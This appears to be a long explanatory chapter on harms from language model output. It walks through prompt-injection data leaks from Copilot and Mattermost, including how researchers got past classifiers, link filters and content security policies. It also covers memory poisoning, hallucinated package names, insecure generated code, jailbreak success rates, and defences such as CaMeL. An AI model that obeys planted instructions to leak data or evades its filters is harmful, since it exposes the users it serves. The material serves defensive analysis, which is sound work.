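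### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their e-mails, files and chats. Outsiders can't use a company's Copilot, but they can send its employees an e-mail. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that a single e-mail was enough to extract data. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how they did it.

The e-mail's text told the model to find the most sensitive item in its context and put it in the address of an image. Copilot's context could include the employee's chat history and any files or messages it had retrieved. The steps were otherwise much like those in the kettle example, except that Microsoft had safeguards in place and the researchers had to get past each one:

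| Safeguard | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looked for prompt injection in incoming text | Addressed the instructions to the e-mail's human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| A filter that removed outside links and images from answers | Used a second Markdown notation, which puts the address on a separate line and which the filter didn't recognise |
| A content security policy, which is a list of sites from which the browser may load images | Chose an address on the list, belonging to Microsoft Teams, that would fetch any other address on request |
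| Copilot's habit of naming its sources | Told the recipient not to refer to the e-mail, for compliance reasons |

The third row adds a second sink. The browser sent its request to Teams, and Teams then contacted the attacker's server. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) classifies this step as server-side request forgery. The policy worked as configured, but its list of permitted sites gave little protection because one of them could pass requests on to any other site.

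Copilot also had to retrieve the e-mail when the employee asked about something else. Retrieval systems commonly split documents into short passages and fetch those closest in meaning to the question. The researchers therefore wrote one long e-mail with many headings, such as employee onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated the instructions under each. They didn't know exactly how Copilot's retrieval worked, but in their tests Copilot fetched the e-mail for questions on various topics.

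An early version of the attack required the employee to click a link, and another required him to accept an invitation to a website. The final version required neither, which is why the researchers call it "zero-click". The employee still had to ask Copilot something that led it to the e-mail. Reddy and Gujral point out that he would then have seen only an answer with what looked like a broken image.

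Microsoft finished a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed the vulnerability in June. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now removes images and the second kind of link from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's material in some settings. Removing images and links makes it harder for a stranger to supply an address. Keeping outside messages out removes the untrusted content altogether, but Copilot's answers may then miss something useful in a customer's e-mail.

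Ravia compares the model to a kind of Unix program that runs with its owner's permissions, no matter who starts it. The sender of an outside e-mail can't read internal files, but the model can, and it may do so when it follows instructions in the e-mail. Hardy's compiler was misused in the same way, through a file name instead of a sentence.

### Mattermost's Jira tool

Mattermost's *CVE-2025-31363* (2025) describes a smaller leak with a similar cause. Mattermost, a workplace chat program, has an AI plugin with a tool for looking things up in Jira, which companies use to track tasks. The software didn't restrict which domains the model could contact through the tool. An attacker with an account could use prompt injection to extract data from a server that the victim had access to. The sink is the tool's request to the domain the model supplied, so the leak doesn't depend on a browser loading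 images.

Mattermost found this flaw itself and published it on 16 April 2025, eight weeks before EchoLeak became public. Customers had to install new versions of the program to get the fix, whereas Microsoft could repair Copilot for everyone at once because it runs the service.

### Links that fill in the prompt

The next two attacks were on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for private users, and started with a link to Microsoft's own website. Such a link can include a prompt, so a recipe page, for instance, could open Copilot with the question "What can I use instead of butter?" already in the box. The security company Varonis found that an attacker could use this feature to submit their own prompt in the account of anyone who clicked the link. The attacker didn't need an outside document, because Copilot received the prompt as the user's message.

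Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes the first attack, in which the sink was Copilot's ability to fetch a web page. The attacker's prompt told Copilot to put something about the user, such as her name, in an address on his server and then fetch that address. Copilot normally required a plausible reason to fetch a page and could remove sensitive data from the address first. To supply a reason, the prompt presented the request as a puzzle about a picture of a bird. *Reprompt* reports that the removal applied only to the first request, so the prompt also told Copilot to do everything twice. In a test with a made-up secret phrase, Copilot removed the phrase from the first address but sent it in the second.

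The attacker's server could then reply with further instructions. In the demonstration, it obtained the time, the user's location, what Copilot had learned about her and a summary of her last conversation. The original link contained none of these later requests, so anyone who inspected it would have underestimated the leak. The exchange continued after the user closed the tab. TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026.

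Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a similar attack that could reach more data. Users can connect Copilot to services such as Gmail, Google Drive and their calendar. After the user clicked the attacker's link once, Copilot could search those services with the permission the user had given it, put what it found into a web address, and fetch that address. In one test, it retrieved the full text of an e-mail containing a password. The researchers had Copilot encode the data in Base64, partly because a filter that looks for passwords is less likely to recognise one in that form.

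The researchers asked Copilot how to make a prompt run without the user pressing Enter. Copilot replied that this was impossible and gave reasons, but one of its explanations named an undocumented setting that worked. The flaw may not have been hard to find, since Microsoft credits three people with finding it, including one of its own employees.

CoSnitch included a second weakness that attackers could exploit without sending any data out. Copilot has a memory that carries facts from one conversation to the next. When a user asked for a summary of a web page, hidden text on the page could get Copilot to save a false claim in this memory, while the user received a normal-looking summary. Changing the user's password would not have removed the entry. In one demonstration, Varonis planted the claim that a known vulnerability posed no risk.

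Saving a note to memory is also a tool call, and it makes Willison's conditions harder to check. An assistant might read a stranger's page on Monday, save some of its text to memory, and open the user's mail on Friday with that text still in context. The Friday conversation would then combine untrusted content with private data, although neither conversation would seem to.

Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped the fix on 18 August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports that Microsoft has not explained what it changed. In the meantime, Microsoft published *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) in June, which records another leak in its business assistant. Varonis calls this flaw SearchLeak and compares it to Reprompt. A year after EchoLeak, blocking individual routes for leaking data had still not made the assistant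 safe from this kind of attack.

### Severity and evidence of real attacks

Two bodies often score the same vulnerability differently. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists a severity of 9.3 out of 10 for EchoLeak from Microsoft and 7.5 from NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. Both use a standard formula that combines a number for how easy the attack is with one for how much damage it does. They agree on 3.9 for ease. NVD puts the damage at 3.6 and adds the two:

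3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5

Microsoft puts the damage at 4.7, partly because it thinks the attack could alter some data as well as reveal it. It also judges that the flaw gives access to something under a different security authority, for which the formula multiplies the total by 1.08:

1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.3

The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the attack crosses a trust boundary. A stranger's e-mail that causes a company's files to leak seems to cross one, so Microsoft's reading is more natural.

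For the Mattermost flaw, NVD has the higher score, at 6.5 according to Chainguard's *CVE-2025-31363*.

| | EchoLeak | Mattermost | Reprompt | CoSnitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (out of 10) | 9.3 from Microsoft, 7.5 from NVD | 3.0 from Mattermost, 6.5 from NVD | Varonis gives none | 8.8 from Microsoft |
| Weakness in MITRE's catalogue | CWE-74, injection in general | CWE-1426, unvalidated model output | Varonis gives none | CWE-77, command injection |
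| Fix | Microsoft's servers, May 2025 | Versions 10.6.0, 10.5.1, 10.4.3 and 9.11.10 | Microsoft, January 2026 | Microsoft's servers, August 2026 |
| Attacks by criminals | US agency CISA listed none in June 2025 | CISA listed none in April 2025 | Varonis doesn't say | Microsoft lists none |

EchoLeak and the Mattermost flaw both come from software that will contact an address the model supplies. Mattermost gave its flaw a much lower severity score because an attacker needs an account, the attack is difficult, the victim has to do something, and the data at risk is limited. An EchoLeak attacker needed only the victim's e-mail address. The sinks are alike, and most of the difference in severity comes from who can influence the output and what the permissions cover.

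The companies also filed these similar flaws under three different entries in MITRE's catalogue. A count of such leaks based on CWE-1426 would include Mattermost's but miss both of Microsoft's.

All four attacks are demonstrations by people who look for flaws and report them. *EchoLeak*'s full title calls it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, and the attack did target a real product. Reddy and Gujral write that earlier prompt injections had caused no confirmed real-world breaches, but no one has confirmed a breach through EchoLeak either, and Ravia reports Microsoft's assurance that it affected no customers. The claim to be first also needs qualifying, because researchers had already extracted data from many products on Willison's list. By Ravia's account, EchoLeak was new because the victim didn't have to direct the assistant to a malicious page and the attacker could take any data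 in the assistant's context.

The lack of known attacks is moderately reassuring. Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone exploited CoSnitch, but it says the theft would look on the network like Copilot fetching any other page, so victims would have had little chance of noticing. Microsoft is better placed to know because it runs the service, although its advisory doesn't explain how it checked. CISA assessed EchoLeak three days after the flaw became public, which left little time for reports to come in.

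A tool call can also do damage without an outside attacker. In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, an assistant acting on its own user's request cancels a doctor's appointment to make room for work. A trusted input therefore does not guarantee a safe output, so the shop should limit what its cancellation tool can do even if it removes every stranger's review from the prompt.

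## Cases that fall between the two

EchoLeak worked whether or not the employee believed Copilot's answer, and a false claim about a kettle can start a fire even when every program handles it properly. Other harms involve both a reader and a program, and people disagree about what to call them. Two questions help sort these cases: what harm would remain if the output were only ink on paper (the paper test), and what harm would remain if only programs processed it (the no-reader test).

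### Flawed code that a developer accepts

Suppose the shop's programmer asks a model for a function that saves customers' messages in a log file. The function works but writes each message exactly as it arrived. A customer can put a line break in his message and make the second line look like a separate entry, such as a record of a refund that nobody approved. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) found this flaw, called log injection, in nearly all the working code that models wrote for such tasks.

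One study tested 32 models on 119 short programming tasks in five languages. Each task involves an operation with a known security pitfall, but the prompt doesn't mention security. Each model answered each task 100 times, for a total of 380,800 programs. Ordinary tests showed whether each program worked, and an attack input showed whether it was secure.

Among the newest flagship models, the share of programs that worked but failed the security test ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. About 94% of Gemini's programs worked, so roughly three in ten of its working programs were insecure. In every model family, the newest models wrote secure, working code more often than the earliest ones, but some flaws returned after an upgrade. These rates are probably higher than for code in general, because every task contains a pitfall.

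In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave coding agents longer tasks, 186 feature requests in real open-source projects. The agent that completed the most requests, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote working code for 57% of them, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%. In one case, its password check responded faster for some existing accounts than for nonexistent ones, which would let an attacker work out which usernames were real. The models are from 2025, and the researchers chose features that a human programmer had also once implemented insecurely.

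*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found a lower rate in real projects, where a scanner gave new warnings for 104 of 675 security-related changes proposed by AI tools (15.4%). But the scanner looks for known bad patterns and would miss other flaws.

The log function does nothing by itself when printed on paper. But the shop's programmer could believe it is sound and type it in, and customers could then forge log entries. This harm is content-level under the paper test, as a case of mistaken reliance. If a coding agent writes the function and the shop's software deploys it without anyone reading it, the flaw does the same damage, but the harm is application-level under the no-reader test.

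A log that anyone can forge is a security vulnerability in the shop's finished software, whoever wrote or read the code. But the tests classify how the model's output introduced that weakness. OWASP lists insecure generated code under improper output handling in its 2025 edition, which suits a company that runs such code unread better than one whose developers review it.

Reviewing the code doesn't always help. In a user study by Perry and colleagues, which *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reviews, people with an AI assistant produced less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to think it was secure. In vibe coding, people describe the software they want and barely read the code. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports that researchers scanned more than 43,000 security advisories and by April 2026 had traced 74 vulnerabilities to AI coding tools. They could trace a flaw only where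 the tool had left a signature in the code's history, so 74 is a minimum. The classification also depends on whether anyone read the code before accepting it, which a signature doesn't show.

The security of generated code can also depend on the library it uses. For tasks that involved checking a signed token, Santos de Moura and colleagues found that 73% of working solutions in Go were insecure, compared with 4% in Python. Python's library does not decode a token until the programmer specifies an algorithm, so almost every Python solution specified one. Most of the other solutions accepted any algorithm of the same type.

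### Invented packages

Programmers routinely install packages of ready-made code from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, where anyone can upload a package. Models sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can find the name of such a package by asking a model programming questions, upload harmful code under that name, and wait for the model to recommend the package to someone else.

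Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models invent package names. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models, using questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and tasks based on descriptions of popular packages. They collected the install commands in the answers and asked each model which packages its code and the original task would need. Of the 2.23 million package names this produced, 19.7% didn't exist, and these included 205,474 different names. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones.

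The attack works only if a name comes up again. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. An attacker could therefore find the names that recur by repeating a question a few times. He would still have to guess which model his victims use, because 81% of the invented names came from only one model.

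*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, with the same kinds of prompts. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned didn't exist, which is close to the earlier commercial average. The comparison is only approximate, because Churilov extracted names from the models' answers, while Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models to list packages. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' products.

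Small models that people run on their own computers can be much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a small Qwen model named 100,896 packages, of which 48,330 (48%) didn't exist.

Attackers don't seem to be registering many of these names yet. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names, about 1%, had become real packages within roughly six months. At least one of the packages contained malware, but he didn't inspect the contents of most of the others. His list of shared names was accidentally public during that time, and people registered the names on it at about the same rate as unpublished ones, though the comparison was too small to detect anything but a large increase. The models also recommended at least 23 names whose packages had already hosted malware, which the registries had removed.

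The classification again depends on who acts. Spracklen told his university, the University of Texas at San Antonio, that the attack takes only one command of a kind most programmers type every day. The harm is content-level if a developer reads the package name and types the command that installs the attacker's package, and application-level if an agent installs it without telling her.

Unusually, the danger from a recommended package name can change while the output stays the same. Before anyone registers the name, the recommendation is false and the install command fails. Once an attacker registers it, the package exists, the command works, and harm becomes possible. Checking that a package exists therefore doesn't show that it is safe. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) used a classifier to flag 179 suspicious recommendations from local coding models, and half of the names existed on PyPI. One of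 these was "skimage", although the well-known image library is called "scikit-image".

Spracklen and colleagues classify registering a package name that a model has invented as a package confusion attack, the same family as registering common misspellings of popular packages. On that view, the invented name replaces the typing error, and the attack happens in the registry and the installer. This description is reasonable for the people who run registries, but it leaves out that the developer types an unfamiliar name because she trusts the model's recommendation.

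### Links and commands that people follow

Suppose a reviewer gets the shop's assistant to end a kettle summary with "Register your warranty here" and a link to a copy of the shop's login page. A shopper opens the link and enters her password, which goes to the reviewer. The harm is content-level, even though it involves an attacker, a link and a stolen password. The browser correctly opened the page she asked for, and the harm depended on someone reading the summary. She could have lost her password the same way by reading the address on paper and typing it in.

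Commands that a user pastes are a similar case. A man asks an assistant why his printer has stopped, and the assistant gives him a command to paste into his terminal, the window where people type shell commands. The assistant has no tool for running commands, so he runs it himself, with his own permissions. If the command deletes his files, the damage happens in the shell but depends on his trusting the answer. Removing an assistant's shell tool therefore stops it from running harmful commands directly, but users can still run the ones it suggests.

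OWASP warns that putting model output into e-mail templates without escaping could lead to phishing. Escaping would stop the output from adding a fake login form to the message, but it would not change a plain sentence asking a customer to confirm her password at a certain address.

People can also follow a bad link that nobody planted. Packages for the programming language Go are often hosted on GitHub. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that when small coding models were asked for Go packages, they invented more than half of the GitHub addresses they gave. An attacker who managed to create a project at one of those addresses could supply the code that a developer downloads.

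Security teams have good reasons to treat some of these cases as their responsibility. The shopper trusts the warranty link because it appears on the shop's own page, where the reviewer could not have put it directly, and Google's reward programme for AI flaws has a category for phishing. Someone judging only the wording would reply that a link in a convincing letter does the same damage. Each view is partly right, since the planted review exploits the application and the warranty message deceives the shopper.

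Neither test detects the harm from another kind of link. Suppose the summary shows the words "See more photos", and the link's address contains the shopper's town. When she clicks, the reviewer learns her town. If the summary is printed on paper, the link is just three harmless words. If nobody reads the page, nobody clicks and the browser sends nothing.

### A wrong label that software obeys

A lender's software sends each loan application to a model and accepts only "approve" or "reject" as a reply. The model writes "reject" for a woman who meets every criterion, and the software refuses her the loan. No injection was involved, and an allowlist would not help because "reject" is on it. The harm is application-level by the no-reader test, because she is refused the loan whether or not she reads the refusal letter.

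A wrong label is not in itself a security vulnerability, because it doesn't let anyone read, change or block something without permission. But suppose another applicant hides a sentence in his payslip that gets the model to approve him. He has changed a decision without permission, using a vulnerability that existed before he applied, since any applicant's text could have steered the lender's decision. The woman's rejection is still an ordinary error unless someone used that vulnerability against her.

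Many people would call her refusal a content problem because the label is wrong about her. OWASP's 2026 list would count it as misinformation, and Lin and colleagues, who divide the field by intent, would call it a safety problem. These descriptions concern the mistake or its cause, so the harm can still take an application-level route. The route matters to the lender because no one reads the label, so a disclaimer beside it would be useless. A rule that sends every "reject" to a loan officer would give someone a chance to notice the mistake.

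### A request to delete every table

In OWASP's example, a user asks a chat window for a query that deletes every database table, and the database runs what the model writes. The harm is application-level by the no-reader test. Whether the application has a security vulnerability depends on the user's permissions, which the example doesn't specify:

| What happens | May the person behind it delete tables? | Security vulnerability? |
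|---|---|---|
| A customer asks the chat window to delete every table | No | Yes |
| The database administrator asks for the same thing and means it | Yes | No |
| The administrator asks for a list of old tables, and the model writes a query that deletes them | Yes | No, but the application is unreliable |
| A stranger's text gets the administrator's assistant to delete them | No | Yes |

In the customer's case, the application has given the model more privileges than the customer has. The administrator could have typed the same query directly, so the chat window doesn't let her do anything new. In the last row, the assistant is a confused deputy, and checking the administrator's permissions would not reveal the stranger's involvement.

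The case in the third row is not a security vulnerability, because nobody gains anything they lack permission for. Someone could reasonably object that an application that deletes tables when asked to list them is dangerous, and a company would want to fix it as urgently as many vulnerabilities. The company should probably require confirmation before deleting tables, which would protect it from both this mistake and a stranger trying to delete them.

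### False citations in court

A lawyer asks a model for earlier rulings that support her client, and the model invents three. She files a brief that cites them. The opposing lawyer spends hours looking for the rulings, the judge penalises the lawyer who filed the brief, and her client may lose an argument that real rulings would have supported. The harm is content-level by both tests, because it could all happen with a paper brief, and because the invented rulings would mislead no one if the court's computer stored the file and nobody opened it.

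The downstream system here is, loosely speaking, an institution. A court can resemble a program with permissions because it accepts documents only from certain people and in certain forms, a client can lose because of a filing rule, and its decisions bind people who never read them. But clerks, lawyers and judges carry out its procedures by reading, and any of them can doubt a citation and look it up, whereas a database runs a valid query without this kind of check.

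Some of the court's work could become application-level if the court installed software that checks every citation and automatically rejects briefs containing one it can't find. If the software rejected the lawyer's brief on the last day for filing, her client would lose the right to appeal. The software's response to the invented ruling would cause that loss, even though the ruling itself misled the lawyer.

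### Does every harm have one route?

The best argument for a sharp line between content-level and application-level risks is that text does nothing until a person or a program interprets it. A person understands what the words mean, while a program applies its rules to the characters. For example, an insult can hurt a shopper who reads it but not a database, and reading SQL doesn't execute it. The classification of each harm should therefore depend on whether a person or a program interpreted the output. If a false kettle summary contains an apostrophe, it can lead to a fire when a shopper believes it and also make a database query fail, but these are separate harms.

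This works when only one of them acts on the output. In a mixed chain, several do so in turn, and the answer depends on which one counts:

| Case | First to act on the output | Last to act before the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed code, reviewed by a developer | The developer | The shop's server, which writes a forged log entry |
| Invented package, installed by hand | The developer | Her computer, which runs the attacker's code |
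| Fake warranty link | The shopper | The shop's login system, which accepts the stolen password |
| Wrong loan label | The lender's software | The lender's software |
| Query that deletes every table | The database | The database |
| False citations | The lawyer | The judge |

If the first to act decides the matter, the invented package is content-level. If the last does, it is application-level, but so is nearly every fraud that ends with a computer accepting a password or a payment. The tests avoid choosing between the two by removing the reader or the program, and this is why the link behind "See more photos" escapes them. Its harm needs both, so removing either one leaves nothing:

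total harm = C + A + interaction

The paper test detects content-level harm (C), and the no-reader test detects application-level harm (A). For that link, both are zero, and all the harm comes from the interaction between content and application. The claim that every harm has one route is therefore false, because it implies that the interaction is always zero.

Nor can we divide the harm from a mixed chain into a reader's share and a program's share. The chance of an infection through an invented package is a product:

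P(infection) = P(invented name) × P(malware under that name) × P(someone installs it)

Churilov's figures allow a rough guess at the product of the first two factors. If 4.5% of mentions are invented, 1.1% of invented names get registered and one registration in 25 contains malware, then about two mentions in 100,000 point to malware. This assumes that registered names come up as often as the others and that the packages he didn't inspect are harmless, so the result could be far too low. Nobody has measured the third factor, but halving any of the three would halve the total risk. A warning that persuades half of all developers not to install unfamiliar packages would prevent as many infections as a registry that blocks half of the malicious ones, so no one factor can be said to account for more of the harm than another.

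Defenders of the distinction can reply that each link of the chain still has a definite type. Churilov lists six stages in the attack, three of which happen after the developer asks her question. Adding her decision to install the package gives this sequence:

1. The model names a package, and the developer believes it is the one she needs. This link is content-level.
2. She enters the name in an install command, and the package manager fetches whatever has that name. This link is application-level, because a program acts on text from the model.
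3. Her computer runs the package. This is ordinary malware, since the code came from the attacker and not from the model.

This reply is mostly convincing. It drops the claim that every harm has one route but keeps what a developer needs to know: what will interpret the text next and what to check for at that point. She can look up who publishes the package before installing it, and her employer can configure the package manager to accept only approved names, without either of them deciding what to call the whole attack.

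Some links are still hard to classify. If a second model receives the output, for example to check a loan decision, a confident but wrong explanation may lead it to accept the decision. This link is application-level by definition because the second model is a program, but encoding the explanation would not help because the harm comes from its meaning.

A person's approval can be ambiguous too. The reference solutions to the tasks in Zhao and colleagues' study average 175 lines of code. A developer who reads all 175 lines before clicking "accept" is a reader, but if she reads almost nothing and clicks because the tests passed, her approval works more like an automatic step in the software. The record shows the same click in both cases, and many developers probably read only some of the lines.

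## Whether one safeguard can cover both risks

The shop would save work if it could check each kettle summary once, as soon as it left the model, and then send it to the shopper, the browser, the database and the label printer without further precautions. The argument that no such check exists goes as follows:

1. Whether a string is safe depends on the sink that receives it.
2. A content filter judges what a string means without knowing where it will go.
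3. So no such filter can make output safe for every sink.
4. Encoding and isolation leave the meaning of output unchanged.
5. So harmful advice stays harmful after either of them.

This is a good argument against relying on any of the usual checks alone, but each of its premises has exceptions.

### Testing the premises

The word "exit" is harmless on a web page but ends the session if a shell runs it, and the lender's software refuses a loan when it receives the word "reject". Banning apostrophes, semicolons and angle brackets would therefore not make a string safe everywhere, since neither word contains any of them.

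A short enough list of permitted outputs is an exception. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer-service chatbot that can only choose from a few fixed actions, such as linking to the customer's last order or sending the customer to the password-change page. The shop's staff could check in advance what each option means and how it affects each downstream system. This would cover most of both risks, although the model could still choose the wrong option and could no longer summarise reviews.

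Some content filters also look for misuse of software. Llama Guard, Meta's family of open filters, has a category for abuse of code interpreters, which are programs that run code a model writes. This category may catch an attempt to break out of an isolated machine. It isn't meant to catch harmless text such as "The kettle's lid comes loose", whose apostrophe can break a carelessly written database query. The text of a command to delete a table also doesn't show whether the database administrator or a customer asked for it.

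A developer could give the filter this information, along with a description of the sink. The filter would then have to predict how the database will parse a string and what the account is allowed to do, although the database can determine both exactly. A filter and a parser fail for different reasons, so they remain separate checks even if a company sells them as one product.

Encoding doesn't change how "Safe to leave on with no water in it" looks on the screen, so the sentence is just as dangerous afterwards. Isolation can do slightly more. If an assistant can't send mail, fewer people will see a false claim it writes, but those who do see it are no better protected.

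Limiting the model's input is the best example of one safeguard that addresses both risks. If a shop keeps customers' addresses out of its assistant's prompt, the model can't tell one shopper where another lives (a content-level harm) or put the address in an image link (an application-level harm). Removing strangers' reviews from the prompt would also reduce both risks. But the shop can't withhold everything, because the assistant needs some of this material to be useful.

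### Refusal training and content filters

Refusal training changes the model itself. The developer collects requests that the model should not fulfil and trains it to refuse them. The model has to generalise from these examples to requests it hasn't seen, so it sometimes answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

A content filter is a separate classifier that reads the user's prompt, the model's output or both. It scores how likely the text is to belong to a forbidden category, and the application blocks anything that scores above a threshold set by the developer. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text.

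*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, compared these safeguards on a sample of prompts from people trying to defeat them. An attempt counted as a success if the answer was at least half as detailed as one from a model without safety training.

| Safeguards | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and a filter on prompts | 2% |
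| Refusal training and filters on prompts and outputs | 0.5% |

Refusal training looks weak here partly because people wrote these prompts to get around it, so the 14% is not an estimate of how often the model complies with a plain harmful request. Even without safeguards, most attempts failed, presumably because many of the prompts were bad at getting a detailed answer.

An improved version of the filters wrongly blocked about 1.74% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chatbot. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for a later two-stage system. A very small classifier monitors every exchange while the model writes, and a larger one, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the suspicious cases. The system adds 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation of filters did.

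The 0.5% is a share of attackers' attempts, and the 0.05% is a share of all users' queries. Neither figure measures the chance that a determined person eventually succeeds.

### Attackers who can try again

If a filter misses a share p of attempts and an attacker makes n independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a safeguard misses 1% of attacks, the chance that at least one of 500 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The chance reaches about 50% after 69 attempts.

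| Share of attempts the filter misses | One attempt | 50 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 39.5% | 99.3% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 22.2% | 91.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

Real attempts are not independent. A classifier that blocks a prompt once will probably block an identical copy. But an attacker can learn from failed attempts, and researchers have defeated many published defences by adapting their attacks to them. A provider can also close a suspicious account long before the 500th attempt. An attacker who e-mails 500 people and waits for their assistants to read the message needs no account, so the provider has less opportunity to intervene this way.

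Averages are still a sensible measure for much content-level harm. A tenant who asks about the deadline for an eviction appeal is not trying to get a wrong answer. If a model misinforms 1% of such tenants, reducing the rate to 0.5% halves the number who miss their deadline as a result. By contrast, a thief who wants a company's customer file loses little by failing 499 times if the next attempt gets him the whole file. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, therefore calls 99% a failing grade in application security.

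Advice on building weapons is an exception among content-level risks because the person asking wants the forbidden answer and can keep trying, and one success could contribute to many deaths. Anthropic therefore looks for universal jailbreaks, techniques that work on a whole set of questions. In its tests of the two-stage system, nobody found one that got the model to answer all eight target questions in half as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

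Having to get eight answers hinders an attacker less than one might expect. With a miss rate of 0.5% and up to 500 independent attempts at each question, he would get all eight with probability

(1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰)⁸ ≈ 51%

He would typically need more than a thousand suspicious prompts to do it, however, so the provider would have many chances to notice him.

### Rules that no filter can enforce perfectly

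Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a filter can avoid both misses and false alarms exactly when the rule it enforces is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes with the correct yes or no. The proof assumes that the model can produce any finite string. The rule "contains no angle brackets" is decidable, but general rules about whether a statement is true, or what a program will do when it runs, are not. For an undecidable rule, every filter misclassifies infinitely many strings. *LLM Censorship* (2023) reached a similar conclusion about filters that try to recognise harmful programs.

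The theorem does not rule out a useful filter. It sets no minimum for the average error, so a filter that misjudges infinitely many strings could still almost never misjudge one that people see. Real outputs also have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them, and any rule about a finite set of strings is decidable in principle, though the full list would be too long to write out.

More usefully, Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on a specified set of actions. A monitor watches a running program and can stop each action before it happens. It can therefore block every order cancellation, even though a filter might miss some of the reviews that would lead the assistant to cancel an order.

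### What application-side safeguards guarantee

Several common safeguards limit what a downstream system can do with a model's output. When developers implement them correctly, they work on the 500th attempt as well as on the first. Their guarantees are narrow:

| Safeguard | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding for the context | The summary adds only text to the page | The text is false, or the developer uses the wrong encoding for that part of the page |
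| Parameterised query | A value can't change the command | The value is false, or is another customer's order number |
| Content security policy | The browser loads scripts and images only from listed sites | A listed site passes requests on to an attacker |
| Allowlisted addresses | A tool contacts only approved addresses | An attacker can read what the tool posts at one of them |
| Isolation | Code can't affect anything outside its own machine | Someone relies on a wrong result |
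| Least privilege | The model can't exceed the permissions it has | An attacker misuses those permissions |
| User confirmation | The action waits for a person | She approves it without understanding it |

The guarantees also depend on whoever writes the lists and permissions, since EchoLeak got data out through an address that Copilot's policy permitted.

Microsoft combines such measures with filters, according to its July 2025 account of its defences. The company calls a defence probabilistic if it makes an attack less likely to work, and deterministic if it guarantees that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does.

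Its probabilistic defences include Spotlighting, which helps a model tell untrusted text from the user's instructions. The application can put random markers around the text, insert a special character between its words, or encode all of it in Base64. The system prompt then tells the model to ignore any instructions in that text. A classifier called Prompt Shields scans incoming material for attacks.

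Microsoft assumes that some injections will get past both. A company can label sensitive files and stop Copilot from using them, and Microsoft blocks some images and links that could carry data to an attacker. Where a risk remains, Microsoft relies on the user's consent. For example, Copilot can draft an e-mail in Outlook, but the user has to send it.

A deterministic defence covers only the attack it was designed for, as the later leaks from Copilot showed. Some leaks are also very hard to prevent. Microsoft points out that an attacker who can observe whether an assistant calls a certain tool can learn one bit of information, such as whether the user has a meeting on Friday.

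### Labels that follow the data

A more general defence is to track untrusted text wherever it goes. Software attaches a label to every piece of data, and a model's output is no more trusted than the least trusted text the model read. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write the rule as

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

Here z is derived from x and y, ℓ is a label, and ⊔ combines two labels into one at least as restrictive as either. One untrusted review among forty makes the whole summary untrusted, even if that review had no effect on it. The rule is this strict because software can't determine precisely which passages influenced an answer.

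Labels can also record who may read something. If Ann, Bea and Carl may read a sales report, and Bea, Carl and Dan may read a price list, only Bea and Carl may read a summary of both.

Kolluri and colleagues say that two policies are enough for most tool calls. One allows an action with consequences, such as cancelling an order, only if the decision came from trusted text. The other allows a message to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents.

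A simple assistant would be almost useless under the first policy. After it had read one review, all its later decisions would count as untrusted, so the software would not cancel an order even when the shopper asked. In 2023, Willison proposed a way around this called the Dual LLM pattern. A privileged model has tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools.

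### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed this idea into a system called CaMeL in 2025. Suppose a purchasing manager asks her assistant to find a supplier's address in her latest e-mail and send the kettle order there. The privileged model reads her request, without the e-mail, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
email = get_latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the supplier's address", email)
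send_email(address, kettle_order)
```

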